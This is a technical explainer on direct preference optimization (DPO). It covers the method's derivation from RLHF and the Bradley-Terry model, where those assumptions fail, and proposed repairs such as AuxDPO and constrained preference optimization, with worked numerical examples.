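# Direct preference optimization beyond its probabilistic assumptions

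## How DPO is derived and what the derivation assumes

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label marking which answer a rater preferred. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the method from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older and more complex procedure. They showed that, under certain conditions, minimizing a single loss function on the pairs has the same optimum as the full RLHF procedure.

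That formula, the DPO loss, is derived from a probability model of how people choose. Researchers have since applied it, or close variants of it, in settings where the probability model does not hold, such as networks that output no distribution, answers that come with scores instead of comparisons, and labels produced by a machine. The code still runs in these settings, but whether the trained model has the properties that the derivation implies depends on which step has failed, so this section goes through the derivation step by step.

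Developers still use DPO to train language models. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3 (November 2025) and SmolLM 3 (July 2025) among the models trained with DPO, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 (December 2025) among those trained with a combination of DPO and another loss. He thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to use another method that can achieve better results.

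### Policies, preferences and RLHF

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The model in training is therefore a *policy*, $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is a probability distribution over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. Usually it has already learned to follow instructions from example answers.

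RLHF turns preference pairs into a better policy in two stages. In the first, developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a number $r(x,y)$. Raters supply comparisons and not numbers, so something has to connect the two, and the usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

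The log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference of their rewards. A gap of zero gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a gap of 1.1 gives it 75%, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the reward to an Elo score, the rating used in chess. They say the probability reflects which human happens to do the rating, so 75% means that three raters in four would pick the first answer.

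Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood, which means finding the rewards under which the recorded labels are most probable. In the second stage, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (most often proximal policy optimization, PPO) raises the probability of answers that score well. A KL penalty on divergence from the reference model limits how far the policy drifts. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory at once for this pipeline and two for DPO.

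### The derivation in four steps

**Step 1, the objective.** RLHF's second stage looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The number $\beta > 0$ controls the strength of the penalty. The right-hand side expands the KL divergence by its definition, as the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over the policy's own answers.

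**Step 2, the optimum in closed form.** Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of the average of $\log \pi$ minus $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta})$. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ were a probability distribution, this average would itself be a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It is not one, because its values do not sum to one. Dividing by their sum repairs that:

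$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The sum $Z(x)$, called the partition function, depends on the prompt and the reward but not on the policy, so it shifts the objective by a constant and leaves $\pi^*$ as the unique best policy. This policy is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then renormalized.

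The formula is exact but nearly useless on its own, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens.

**Step 3, the reward in terms of the policy.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] \;=\; r(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

The optimal policy determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. One can compute the left-hand side for any policy, and it is called that policy's *implicit reward*.

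**Step 4, substitution into Bradley-Terry.** The Bradley-Terry model contains only a difference of two rewards. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, and it cancels. What remains is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\beta h), \qquad h = \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

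where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $h$ the *log-ratio margin*. The intractable sum has gone. Rafailov and colleagues now put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\, y_w,\, y_l)}\big[\log \sigma(\beta h_\theta)\big]$$

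There is no separate reward network here, and the model generates nothing during training.

### The gradient and its weight

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A step against this gradient pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$ scales this push and equals the probability that the current policy, read as a preference model, assigns to the wrong order. When training starts, the policy is the reference model, so $h_\theta$ is zero and every pair has weight one half. A pair that the policy orders correctly with $\beta h_\theta = 4.6$ has weight 0.01 and little effect, while a pair that it orders wrongly by a large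 margin has a weight close to one.

Without the weight, the objective simply raises the likelihood of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. When Rafailov and colleagues tried this version, the model's output on summarization and dialogue degenerated into meaningless text.

### One pair, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of one half, and three out of four raters prefer A.

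The odds are 3 to 1, so Bradley-Terry puts the reward gap at $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The loss is at its minimum when $\sigma(\beta h)$ equals 0.75, that is, when $\beta h = \log 3$. The reference probabilities are equal and drop out of $h$, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = e^{(\log 3)/\beta} = 3^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces A three times as often as B, which matches the raters' split. At $\beta = 0.1$, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the odds are $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1, so the policy almost never produces B even though a quarter of the raters would have chosen it.

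The RLHF objective has the same optimum, so this is not a defect specific to DPO. If B's reward is zero and A's is 1.10, staying at the reference model gives an average reward of 0.55, while always answering A gives 1.10 at a KL divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for that divergence is 0.07, much less than the gain of 0.55. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty is 0.69, more than the gain, and the 3-to-1 mixture is the best compromise. The implicit reward predicts a preference rate of exactly 75% at both settings, but $\beta$ changes how strongly the policy's behavior amplifies that rate.

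The gradient leads to the same result. Three quarters of the labels favor A and one quarter favor B. At the optimum, each label for A has weight 0.25 and each label for B has weight 0.75, so their contributions to the gradient cancel, and the labels for B keep the policy from moving further toward A.

### What Rafailov and colleagues proved

Step 3 recovers the reward only up to a constant per prompt, which is enough to determine the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt. Two short lemmas show that equivalent rewards imply the same preference probabilities, so preference data cannot distinguish them, and that they lead to the same optimal policy under the KL penalty.

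Their main theorem is that every such class of rewards contains a member of the form $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. This member is unique if the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, as a proposition in the appendix shows. The theorem follows from step 3. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives another reward in the same class, because that term depends only on the prompt. The result is the implicit reward of the policy that is optimal for the original reward. Writing the reward in terms of the policy therefore still allows every pattern of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model can express.

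This theorem is about what an unrestricted policy can represent. The usual claim that DPO and RLHF arrive at the same model requires further conditions. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues state that the global optima of the two objectives coincide when the Bradley-Terry model fits the preferences perfectly and the reward in the RLHF objective is the one that minimizes the logistic loss. Neither condition concerns the path training takes or where it stops.

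### The assumptions and where they enter

Steps 1 to 3 all assume *a policy with positive, computable probabilities that sum to one*. Without a distribution there is no KL divergence to penalize and nothing for $Z$ to normalize, and the logarithm in step 3 requires probabilities above zero. The final loss also requires evaluating $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for both answers in the pair. Language models meet these conditions so easily that the assumption is easy to overlook. The function that produces their token probabilities makes each one positive, and computing the product along the answer takes one pass through the network. The four-line implementation that Lambert prints takes four log-probabilities per pair, subtracts, multiplies by $\beta$ and applies the logistic function. The same code would run on four numbers that are not log-probabilities.

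*Labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, with finite rewards.* Step 4 uses this when it equates the preference probability with $\sigma$ of a reward difference. It is a stronger condition than it looks. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact criterion: when preference probabilities lie strictly between zero and one, a Bradley-Terry representation exists if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of answers,

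$$f(y_1, y_2) + f(y_2, y_3) + f(y_3, y_1) = 0$$

where $f(y, y')$ is the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$. If raters prefer A to B at 3 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, they have to prefer A to C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Should the true figure be 80%, no assignment of rewards fits, although the majority still puts the answers in a consistent order, with A above B and B above C.

The word "finite" excludes deterministic preferences, where a comparison always comes out the same way. If every rater picks A, the log-odds of A being preferred are infinite, so the reward gap would have to be infinite too. In the worked example, there would then be no dissenting labels to balance the gradient.

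For $Z$ to cancel in step 4, the two answers only need to be to the same prompt. If they were to different prompts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, the difference of rewards would keep a term $\beta \log Z(x_1) - \beta \log Z(x_2)$, which would again require the sum over $10^{470}$ answers. Any loss that uses the reward of a single answer would also require this sum.

DPO uses $-\log \sigma$ because it gives the negative log-probability of the observed label under the Bradley-Terry model. Wills and colleagues treat DPO as a logistic prediction problem, in which the input is a prompt with two answers and the output is which answer won. They show that an unrestricted predictor minimizes the expected loss exactly when it equals the true log-odds. A loss that applies a different function to $h$ may still train a good model, but one can no longer read $\sigma(\beta h)$ as an estimate of how many raters agree.

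The derivation assumes that the policy class contains the optimum. Step 2 maximizes over all distributions, but the final loss ranges only over those that a particular network can produce. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) calls the idealized case "tabular", meaning that the policy has a freely adjustable probability for each combination of prompt and answer. Real networks have billions of parameters, far fewer than the number of possible answers, so the implicit rewards they can express form a low-dimensional surface in the space of all rewards. DPO picks the point on that surface whose predicted preferences are closest to the true ones, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. If the true reward lies on the surface, that point corresponds to the RLHF policy. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs are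 compared, even with unlimited data.

The derivation assumes that the preference pairs cover the relevant answers. The loss constrains only the ratios between the policy's probabilities for answers that occur in the data. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that keeping the ratio of two answers' probabilities near its reference value does not keep either probability near its reference value, and that the optimal policy is not unique when there are too few constraints, which is "almost always the case". If the worked example includes a third answer, C, with equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, and the data compare only A and B, then a policy with probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for A, B and C minimizes the loss. So does a policy with probabilities 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, which gives answer C 96% of the time even though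 no rater ever saw it.

Steps 1 and 2 do not have this gap, because they start from a given reward for every answer and a KL penalty averaged over the policy's own answers. The DPO loss provides that control only if the pairs connect all the answers that matter. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO, their squared-error relative of DPO, has a unique minimum among policies that put positive probability on the same answers as the reference model, provided that the answers in the pairs come from a distribution that also gives all of those answers positive probability. For open-ended text, where a dataset holds a handful of answers per prompt, no finite set of pairs comes close to meeting that condition, and what happens to the remaining answers depends on how the network generalizes.

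## What is lost when preferences or models do not fit the Bradley-Terry form

DPO can fail to reach the RLHF policy even with unlimited data, preference pairs that cover every answer, and an optimizer that finds the exact minimum. This happens when no set of rewards reproduces the raters' preferences, when suitable rewards exist but the network cannot express them, and when preferences are deterministic, so the rewards would have to be infinitely far apart. These cases cause different problems and need different fixes.

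### Preferences that no reward reproduces

Suppose raters prefer answer a to b, b to c, and a to c, each 90% of the time. The order is consistent, but these preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, the odds of a beating c are the odds of a beating b times the odds of b beating c. Both are 9 to 1, so a would have to beat c at 81 to 1, or 98.8% of the time.

If the data contain the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives the answers rewards $u$, $0$ and $-u$, and the derivative of the loss vanishes when

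$$\sigma(u) + \sigma(2u) = 0.9 + 0.9$$

which gives $u \approx 1.63$. The fitted model predicts 84% for a over b, 84% for b over c and 96% for a over c. The left side of the equation is the number of wins that the model expects for a in one comparison with each rival, and the right side is the true number. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit always matches these totals and gets single pairs wrong where they conflict.

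Wills and colleagues measure the size of the conflict. They add up the log-odds around a triangle of answers, the sum that has to be zero under Bradley-Terry. In the example it is $\log 9 + \log 9 - \log 9 \approx 2.20$. Squaring this sum and averaging it over random prompts and random triples of answers gives a number they call the *triangle-curl*, $\mathcal{I}$. They then bound the excess risk, which is the gap between DPO's expected loss and the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, including predictors that are not differences of rewards:

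$$\frac{\delta^2}{6}\,\mathcal{I} \;\le\; \text{smallest excess risk} \;\le\; \frac{1}{8}\,(\text{approximation error}) + \frac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}$$

The approximation error is the mean squared distance between the reward differences the network can express and those closest to the true log-odds. The lower bound holds only if all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

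If the three answers above are drawn uniformly and independently, $\mathcal{I}$ is 1.07, because only two in nine triples contain three different answers. The actual excess risk is 0.016, the upper bound is 0.045, and the lower bound, with $\delta = 0.036$, is 0.0002. The upper bound is useful here, but the lower bound shows little more than that the excess risk is not zero.

A larger network reduces only the approximation error. Wills and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks this error goes to zero as depth and width grow, provided the ideal score is a smooth function of its input. The triangle-curl depends only on the raters. In the example, the excess of 0.016 remains even though each answer already has its own free reward. More data can shrink the estimation error, a separate term in their finite-sample bound, but not the curl term.

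Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, argue that a richer model can do worse. A reward model turns an answer into a list of numbers, its embedding, and computes the reward from that. They split the excess loss exactly into an embedding loss, which comes from answers that the embedding cannot tell apart, and an agreement cost, which comes from disagreements that no reward can reconcile. Their example is a cycle in which raters prefer each of three answers to the next two times out of three. An embedding that merges two of the answers must predict a 50% preference rate for a pair whose true rate is 33%. An embedding that separates all three leaves a cycle that no reward can reproduce. They extend the split to DPO, and in reward-learning experiments on three preference datasets, the sum of the two losses was often lowest at an intermediate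 embedding size.

This does not contradict Wills and colleagues. Adding detail to an embedding preserves every reward that could be computed from the coarser version, so the best achievable loss cannot rise. If a richer embedding did worse in the experiments, the cause must be a restriction on the rewards, finite data or the training.

### What the misfit does to the policy

An excess loss of 0.016 is hard to interpret, so Wills and colleagues relate it to *contextual preference accuracy*. This is the share of comparisons in which the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other answer's is higher under the policy than under the reference model, with ties counted as one half. The policy's accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess risk.

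In the 90% example, the fitted rewards rank a above b above c, as the raters do, so there is no shortfall. The mistake is to read $\sigma(\beta h)$ as a rate of agreement, since it gives 96% for a pair on which 90% of raters agree.

For other preferences with an equally consistent order, the fit gets the ranking wrong. Suppose a beats b 55% of the time and c 55% of the time, while b beats c 99% of the time. A majority prefers a to each rival. But the expected wins are 1.10 for a, 1.44 for b and 0.46 for c, so the fit ranks b first and predicts that a beats b only 37.5% of the time. Accuracy over the three pairs falls from a possible 69.7% to 66.3%, and the policy shifts probability from a, the majority's favorite, toward b.

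Wills and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limits as a description of a policy. It measures a change in a ratio, so a policy can score perfectly while both answers become less likely, or while it still produces the rejected answer more often than the preferred one. They leave estimating triangle-curl from real data to future work, so they do not report how large it is in practice.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that Bradley-Terry holds whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt are drawn independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The reward is then $\log(p_+/p_-)$. Conversely, any Bradley-Terry preferences can arise this way from some pair of distributions. Developers who take "good" answers from a strong model and "bad" ones from a weak model therefore get data that fit the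 assumption by construction. The reward they recover measures how much more likely an answer is under the strong model than under the weak one, which may not match the answer's quality.

Pukdee and colleagues show that when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry form, the fitted model depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. Suppose raters prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c 90% of the time each. If almost all the comparisons in the dataset are between a and c, the fitted model predicts that raters prefer a to b 75% of the time. If a and c are almost never compared, it predicts 90%, even though the raters' preferences are the same in both cases.

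### Pooling people who disagree

Mixed populations are one source of such preferences. Even if every rater follows Bradley-Terry with their own rewards, the pool generally will not, because an average of logistic curves is not a logistic curve. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that, with unlimited data, DPO then ranks answers by their Borda count, the probability that a random rater prefers the answer to a random alternative from the dataset. This is the same matching of total wins as above. They argue that the proper target is the average reward across types of user.

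DPO's ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward when users have different preferences. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users give a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third have the opposite taste, and the rest mildly prefer the medium summary (1 against 0 and 0). The long and short summaries average 1.33 and the medium one 1, but DPO ranks the medium one first. It beats each of the others 50.3% of the time because the labels don't record how strongly each user prefers a summary. In another of their examples, raising the share of a third answer in the data from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. They prove that no method can recover the average reward from anonymous labels, so fixing this requires some information about who gave which label, not just a better loss function.

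### A network that cannot express the reward

Raters may follow Bradley-Terry exactly but with a reward that the network cannot express. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO then learns the closest reward the network can express, and that which reward is closest depends on how many times each pair was compared.

The expected DPO loss equals a constant plus

$$\sum_{x,\,y,\,y'} n(x,y,y')\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big\|\, p_\theta(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

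where $n$ counts how often the data compare the two answers, $p^*$ is the true preference rate and $p_\theta$ the policy's prediction. Gopalan, in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, a talk on the same work, warns that there is no general way to predict whether the outcome will be good or bad.

The counterexample has one prompt and three answers, with rewards 2 (best), 1 (middle) and 0 (worst). The reference model gives each answer a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable weight $\theta$ and gives the best, middle and worst answers probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and $1$. It can therefore favor the best answer over the middle one or the reverse, but it cannot make both more likely than the worst. Its implicit rewards are $-\beta\theta$, $\beta\theta$ and $0$, up to a shared constant.

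Suppose nearly all the data compare middle with worst. The true gap is 1, so DPO sets $\beta\theta = 1$. This fits those comparisons perfectly and pushes the best answer down. Working the same example through for other datasets, at $\beta = 10$, gives:

| Comparisons in the data | $\beta\theta$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Almost all middle against worst | 1.00 | 0.97 |
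| All three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 1.01 |
| Almost all best against middle | −0.50 | 1.02 |
| Almost all best against worst | −2.00 | 1.07 |
| RLHF with the true reward, same network | −0.53 | 1.02 |

In the second row, the policy reverses the raters' order of the two leading answers and has a lower average reward than it started with. RLHF with the true reward cannot lower the average reward, because it can always stay at the reference model. In the row with an average reward of 1.07, the policy also does worse than the reference model on the RLHF objective, because it gains 0.07 in reward but incurs a KL penalty of 0.13.

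Good coverage alone does not prevent this failure, which occurs even though the labels are unlimited and correct and the reference model gives substantial probability to every answer. Gopalan and colleagues' general theory uses approximations that are accurate only for large $\beta$, when the policy barely moves. But in this example the implicit reward gaps are exactly linear in $\theta$, so DPO reverses the order at any $\beta$.

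### The repair: AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues base their repair on the observation that, in RLHF near the reference model, many different rewards lead a restricted policy to the same optimum. In the example, adding the same amount to the rewards of the best and middle answers does not change which way $\theta$ should move, because the policy cannot make both answers more likely. DPO uses its one weight to try to fit this component of the reward, even though it does not affect the optimum.

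AuxDPO gives the component a place of its own. It adds an offset $\delta$ for every answer in the training data and learns the offsets together with the policy:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta h_\theta + \delta(y_w) - \delta(y_l)\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \Big\| \operatorname{average}\big[\delta(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] \Big\|^2$$

The second term restricts the offsets to directions that RLHF would ignore. In the example, adding offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 to implicit rewards of 0.5, −0.5 and 0 gives exactly 2, 1 and 0. These values fit every preference rate, so $\beta\theta$ is −0.5 whichever pairs dominate the data. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the minimizer of the expected loss approaches the RLHF policy as $\beta$ grows. In practice, $\beta$ is usually around 0.1, which is far from that regime.

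The experiments tested three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, which consists of preference pairs, and MMLU-Pro, which has difficult exam questions. One set of runs used the same benchmark for training and testing. The other used UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, for training. Llama 3.1 8B started at 25.4% correct answers on MMLU-Pro. After training on UltraFeedback, it reached 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro, it reached 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. When the test was whether the model gives the better answer a higher probability, AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and training data, and lost to IPO in one.

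These gains are large, but it is less clear that the mechanism in the theory causes them. An 8-billion-parameter model has far more weights than a training batch has answers, so the gradients in the penalty term will usually be linearly independent, in which case only zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly. Gopalan and colleagues' implementation for large models applies the constraint as a soft penalty per batch and keeps the offsets from vanishing, so their theorem does not cover it. A free offset can also absorb a mislabeled pair, which would improve results by a different mechanism.

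The best evidence for their explanation is an ablation that trained only part of the network. If limited capacity is the problem, AuxDPO's advantage should grow as the trainable part shrinks. They report a significant advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter inside it. They also report gains at full capacity, especially on unfamiliar benchmarks, so limited capacity may not fully explain the advantage.

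### Deterministic preferences

Consider a pair for which every rater picks the same answer. Its expected loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$, with derivative

$$\frac{d}{dh}\big[-\log \sigma(\beta h)\big] = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h) < 0$$

at every finite $h$. A larger margin always lowers the loss, so there is no minimum, only a limit of zero as $h$ goes to infinity. If instead a share $p < 1$ of raters prefers the answer, the minimum lies at

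$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The policy's odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one are the reference odds times $e^h$, where $h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and $p$ is the probability that the chosen answer is preferred. For $p = 0.99$, $h$ is 4.6 at $\beta = 1$ and 46 at $\beta = 0.1$. At $p = 1$, $h$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the rejected answer's share of the two answers' combined probability goes to zero and the KL penalty no longer keeps the policy close to the reference.

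A separate reward model can prevent this in RLHF if its training ends at a finite reward gap. With a gap of 5 and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference odds by 148. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raised this objection to DPO, which *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* summarizes as overfitting to the preferences at the expense of the KL term. They also tested DPO on a synthetic bandit problem, a choice among a few options with no text involved. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that DPO was prone to overfit in this test, while their squared loss could avoid the problem.

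Most preference datasets record one label per pair, so the observed preference rate is 100% even where raters might disagree. If each answer occurs in only one pair and the network is flexible enough, the training loss has no finite minimum even when the population loss has one. The margin $h$ is then limited by when training stops and by the network parameters that the pairs share. For a pair that can move freely, $e^{\beta h}$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of gradient steps. The margin therefore grows slowly, and reducing the pair's gradient weight from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes about a hundred times as many steps. The learning rate and the stopping point thus partly control how far the policy moves from the reference model, a role the derivation gives to $\beta$.

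Triangle-curl does not help with this case because Wills and colleagues assume that the log-odds are finite and square-integrable, which excludes probabilities of 0 and 1. If a always beats b, b always beats c and a always beats c, the sum around the triangle is infinity plus infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Raising the three rates in the earlier example from 90% to 99%, closer to this limit, increases the upper bound from 0.045 to 0.20 even though the actual excess risk falls from 0.016 to 0.006. Rewards can reproduce a consistent deterministic order as closely as one likes, so the misfit disappears, but there is no finite optimum.

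### Is the equivalence of DPO and RLHF conditional?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, locate the fault elsewhere. They claim that the two methods optimize the same objective if and only if the RLHF-optimal policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one, for every pair in the data. Since that policy's log-odds are the reference model's log-odds plus the reward gap divided by $\beta$, the condition is

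$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

It fails when the reference model leans strongly toward the rejected answer.

In a simple example that violates the condition, three raters in four prefer A to B, so the reward gap is $\log 3$. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that produces A 10% of the time and B 90%, RLHF triples the odds of A from 1:9 to 1:3. Its optimal policy therefore produces A 25% of the time and favors B, the answer that most raters reject. DPO's expected loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h) = 0.75$, which also triples the odds of A, so both methods arrive at the same policy.

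Whenever the derivation's assumptions hold, the minimizer of the expected DPO loss is the RLHF optimum, whichever answer that optimum favors. The "only if" half of the claim is therefore false for expected losses under the model that DPO assumes. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that substituting the optimal policy into Bradley-Terry is valid whatever the sign.

One half of their proof is wrong because it counts only labels that favor $y_w$. To show that the RLHF policy does not minimize the DPO loss, they shift a little probability toward the preferred answer and find that the loss falls. But in the example, one label in four favors the other answer, and at the RLHF policy its effect on the gradient exactly cancels that of the other three. Without such labels, the shift lowers the loss for every pair, including pairs that satisfy the condition, so the argument does not depend on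 the condition being violated. The other half of the proof treats the RLHF policy as a stationary point of the loss, which requires including those labels.

When every label for a pair favors the same answer, DPO pushes $h$ toward infinity, while RLHF with a finite reward stops at a finite margin, so the two methods differ on every such pair. The condition of Yang and colleagues separates the pairs where the two methods differ only in degree from those where they favor different answers. On the latter pairs, DPO trained to its limit favors the answer the raters preferred.

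Yang and colleagues' concern has more substance here, because training does not reach that limit. They define an undesirable region in which the policy has moved toward the preferred answer but still gives it the lower probability. A pair's weight in the gradient starts at one half, however bad the reference model is, and falls as the policy moves toward the preferred answer. If the reference log-odds are −47 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight has dropped to 0.009 by the time the two answers are equally likely. Many such pairs will stall before reaching that point. These pairs count as successes under contextual preference accuracy, since the ratio has moved in the right direction, but Yang and colleagues count them as failures.

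They report that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta = 0.1$. The reference log-odds have a standard deviation of 47, while the reward gap divided by $\beta$ averages only 0.20. The average reward gap is therefore 0.02, which under Bradley-Terry would mean that raters prefer the chosen answer 50.5% of the time. The rewards were evidently not on the Bradley-Terry scale. The 45.5% mostly reflects how often the reference model assigns the rejected text a higher probability, which depends on length and wording as well as quality. A realistic reward scale would lower the percentage, but even a 75% preference corresponds to a reward gap divided by $\beta$ of only 11, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 47.

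### Constrained preference optimization

The remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, constrained preference optimization (CPO), changes the objective. They add a reward for favoring the preferred answer in each training pair, with strength $\gamma$, and derive a loss with a target margin:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta h_\theta - \gamma\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

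They prove that a large enough $\gamma$ makes the optimal policy favor the preferred answer in every pair. No policy can do this if the data contain both orders of the same pair, so the guarantee also requires that each pair always be labeled the same way. They note that ordinary RLHF can favor the rejected answer too, so CPO does not restore an equivalence with RLHF. Its goal is different, and a developer may well prefer that goal when the reference model is poor.

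As written, the formula is also hard to apply to text. A 100-token answer with an average token probability of one half has a probability of about $10^{-30}$, which would make the margin about $10^{30}$. Every pair would then keep a weight of one, as in the unweighted loss that produced meaningless text for Rafailov and colleagues. Yang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.25, which makes sense only with some rescaling, such as averaging the probability per token, but the formula does not include any.

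In their experiments, Llama 3 8B Instruct won 32.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, when trained with CPO and 28.9% when trained with DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark, the win rates corrected for answer length were 26.6% for CPO and 25.1% for DPO. The gap widened when they deliberately weakened the reference model by first training it on rejected answers from 20% to 40% of the data. DPO's corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was then 15% to 17%, and CPO's was 24% to 28%. These results support the practical half of their argument, that DPO recovers poorly from a bad starting point.

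Another comparison is evidence against their explanation of why CPO works. They ran DPO with the reference log-odds clipped at zero, which removes the negative targets they blame for the failure and adds nothing else. This version scored 23.9%, against 34.0% for CPO under the same evaluator, so most of that gap must come from something other than the sign of the target.

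## Models that give one fixed output

Many networks are deterministic, meaning they always return the same output for a given input. For example, a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph returns a number, and one that outlines a tumor in a scan returns a mask, which marks every pixel as tumor or background. These models therefore have no probabilities for DPO to compare.

The derivation breaks down if the model's output is given a probability of one and every other answer a probability of zero. The KL divergence between two such point masses is zero if they coincide and infinite if they don't, so any change to an output carries an infinite penalty. The closed-form optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by a positive factor, so answers with zero probability stay at zero. The best policy is therefore the reference model, whatever the reward. The DPO loss is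 also undefined when the network outputs neither answer of a pair, because $h$ then contains the logarithm of zero divided by zero.

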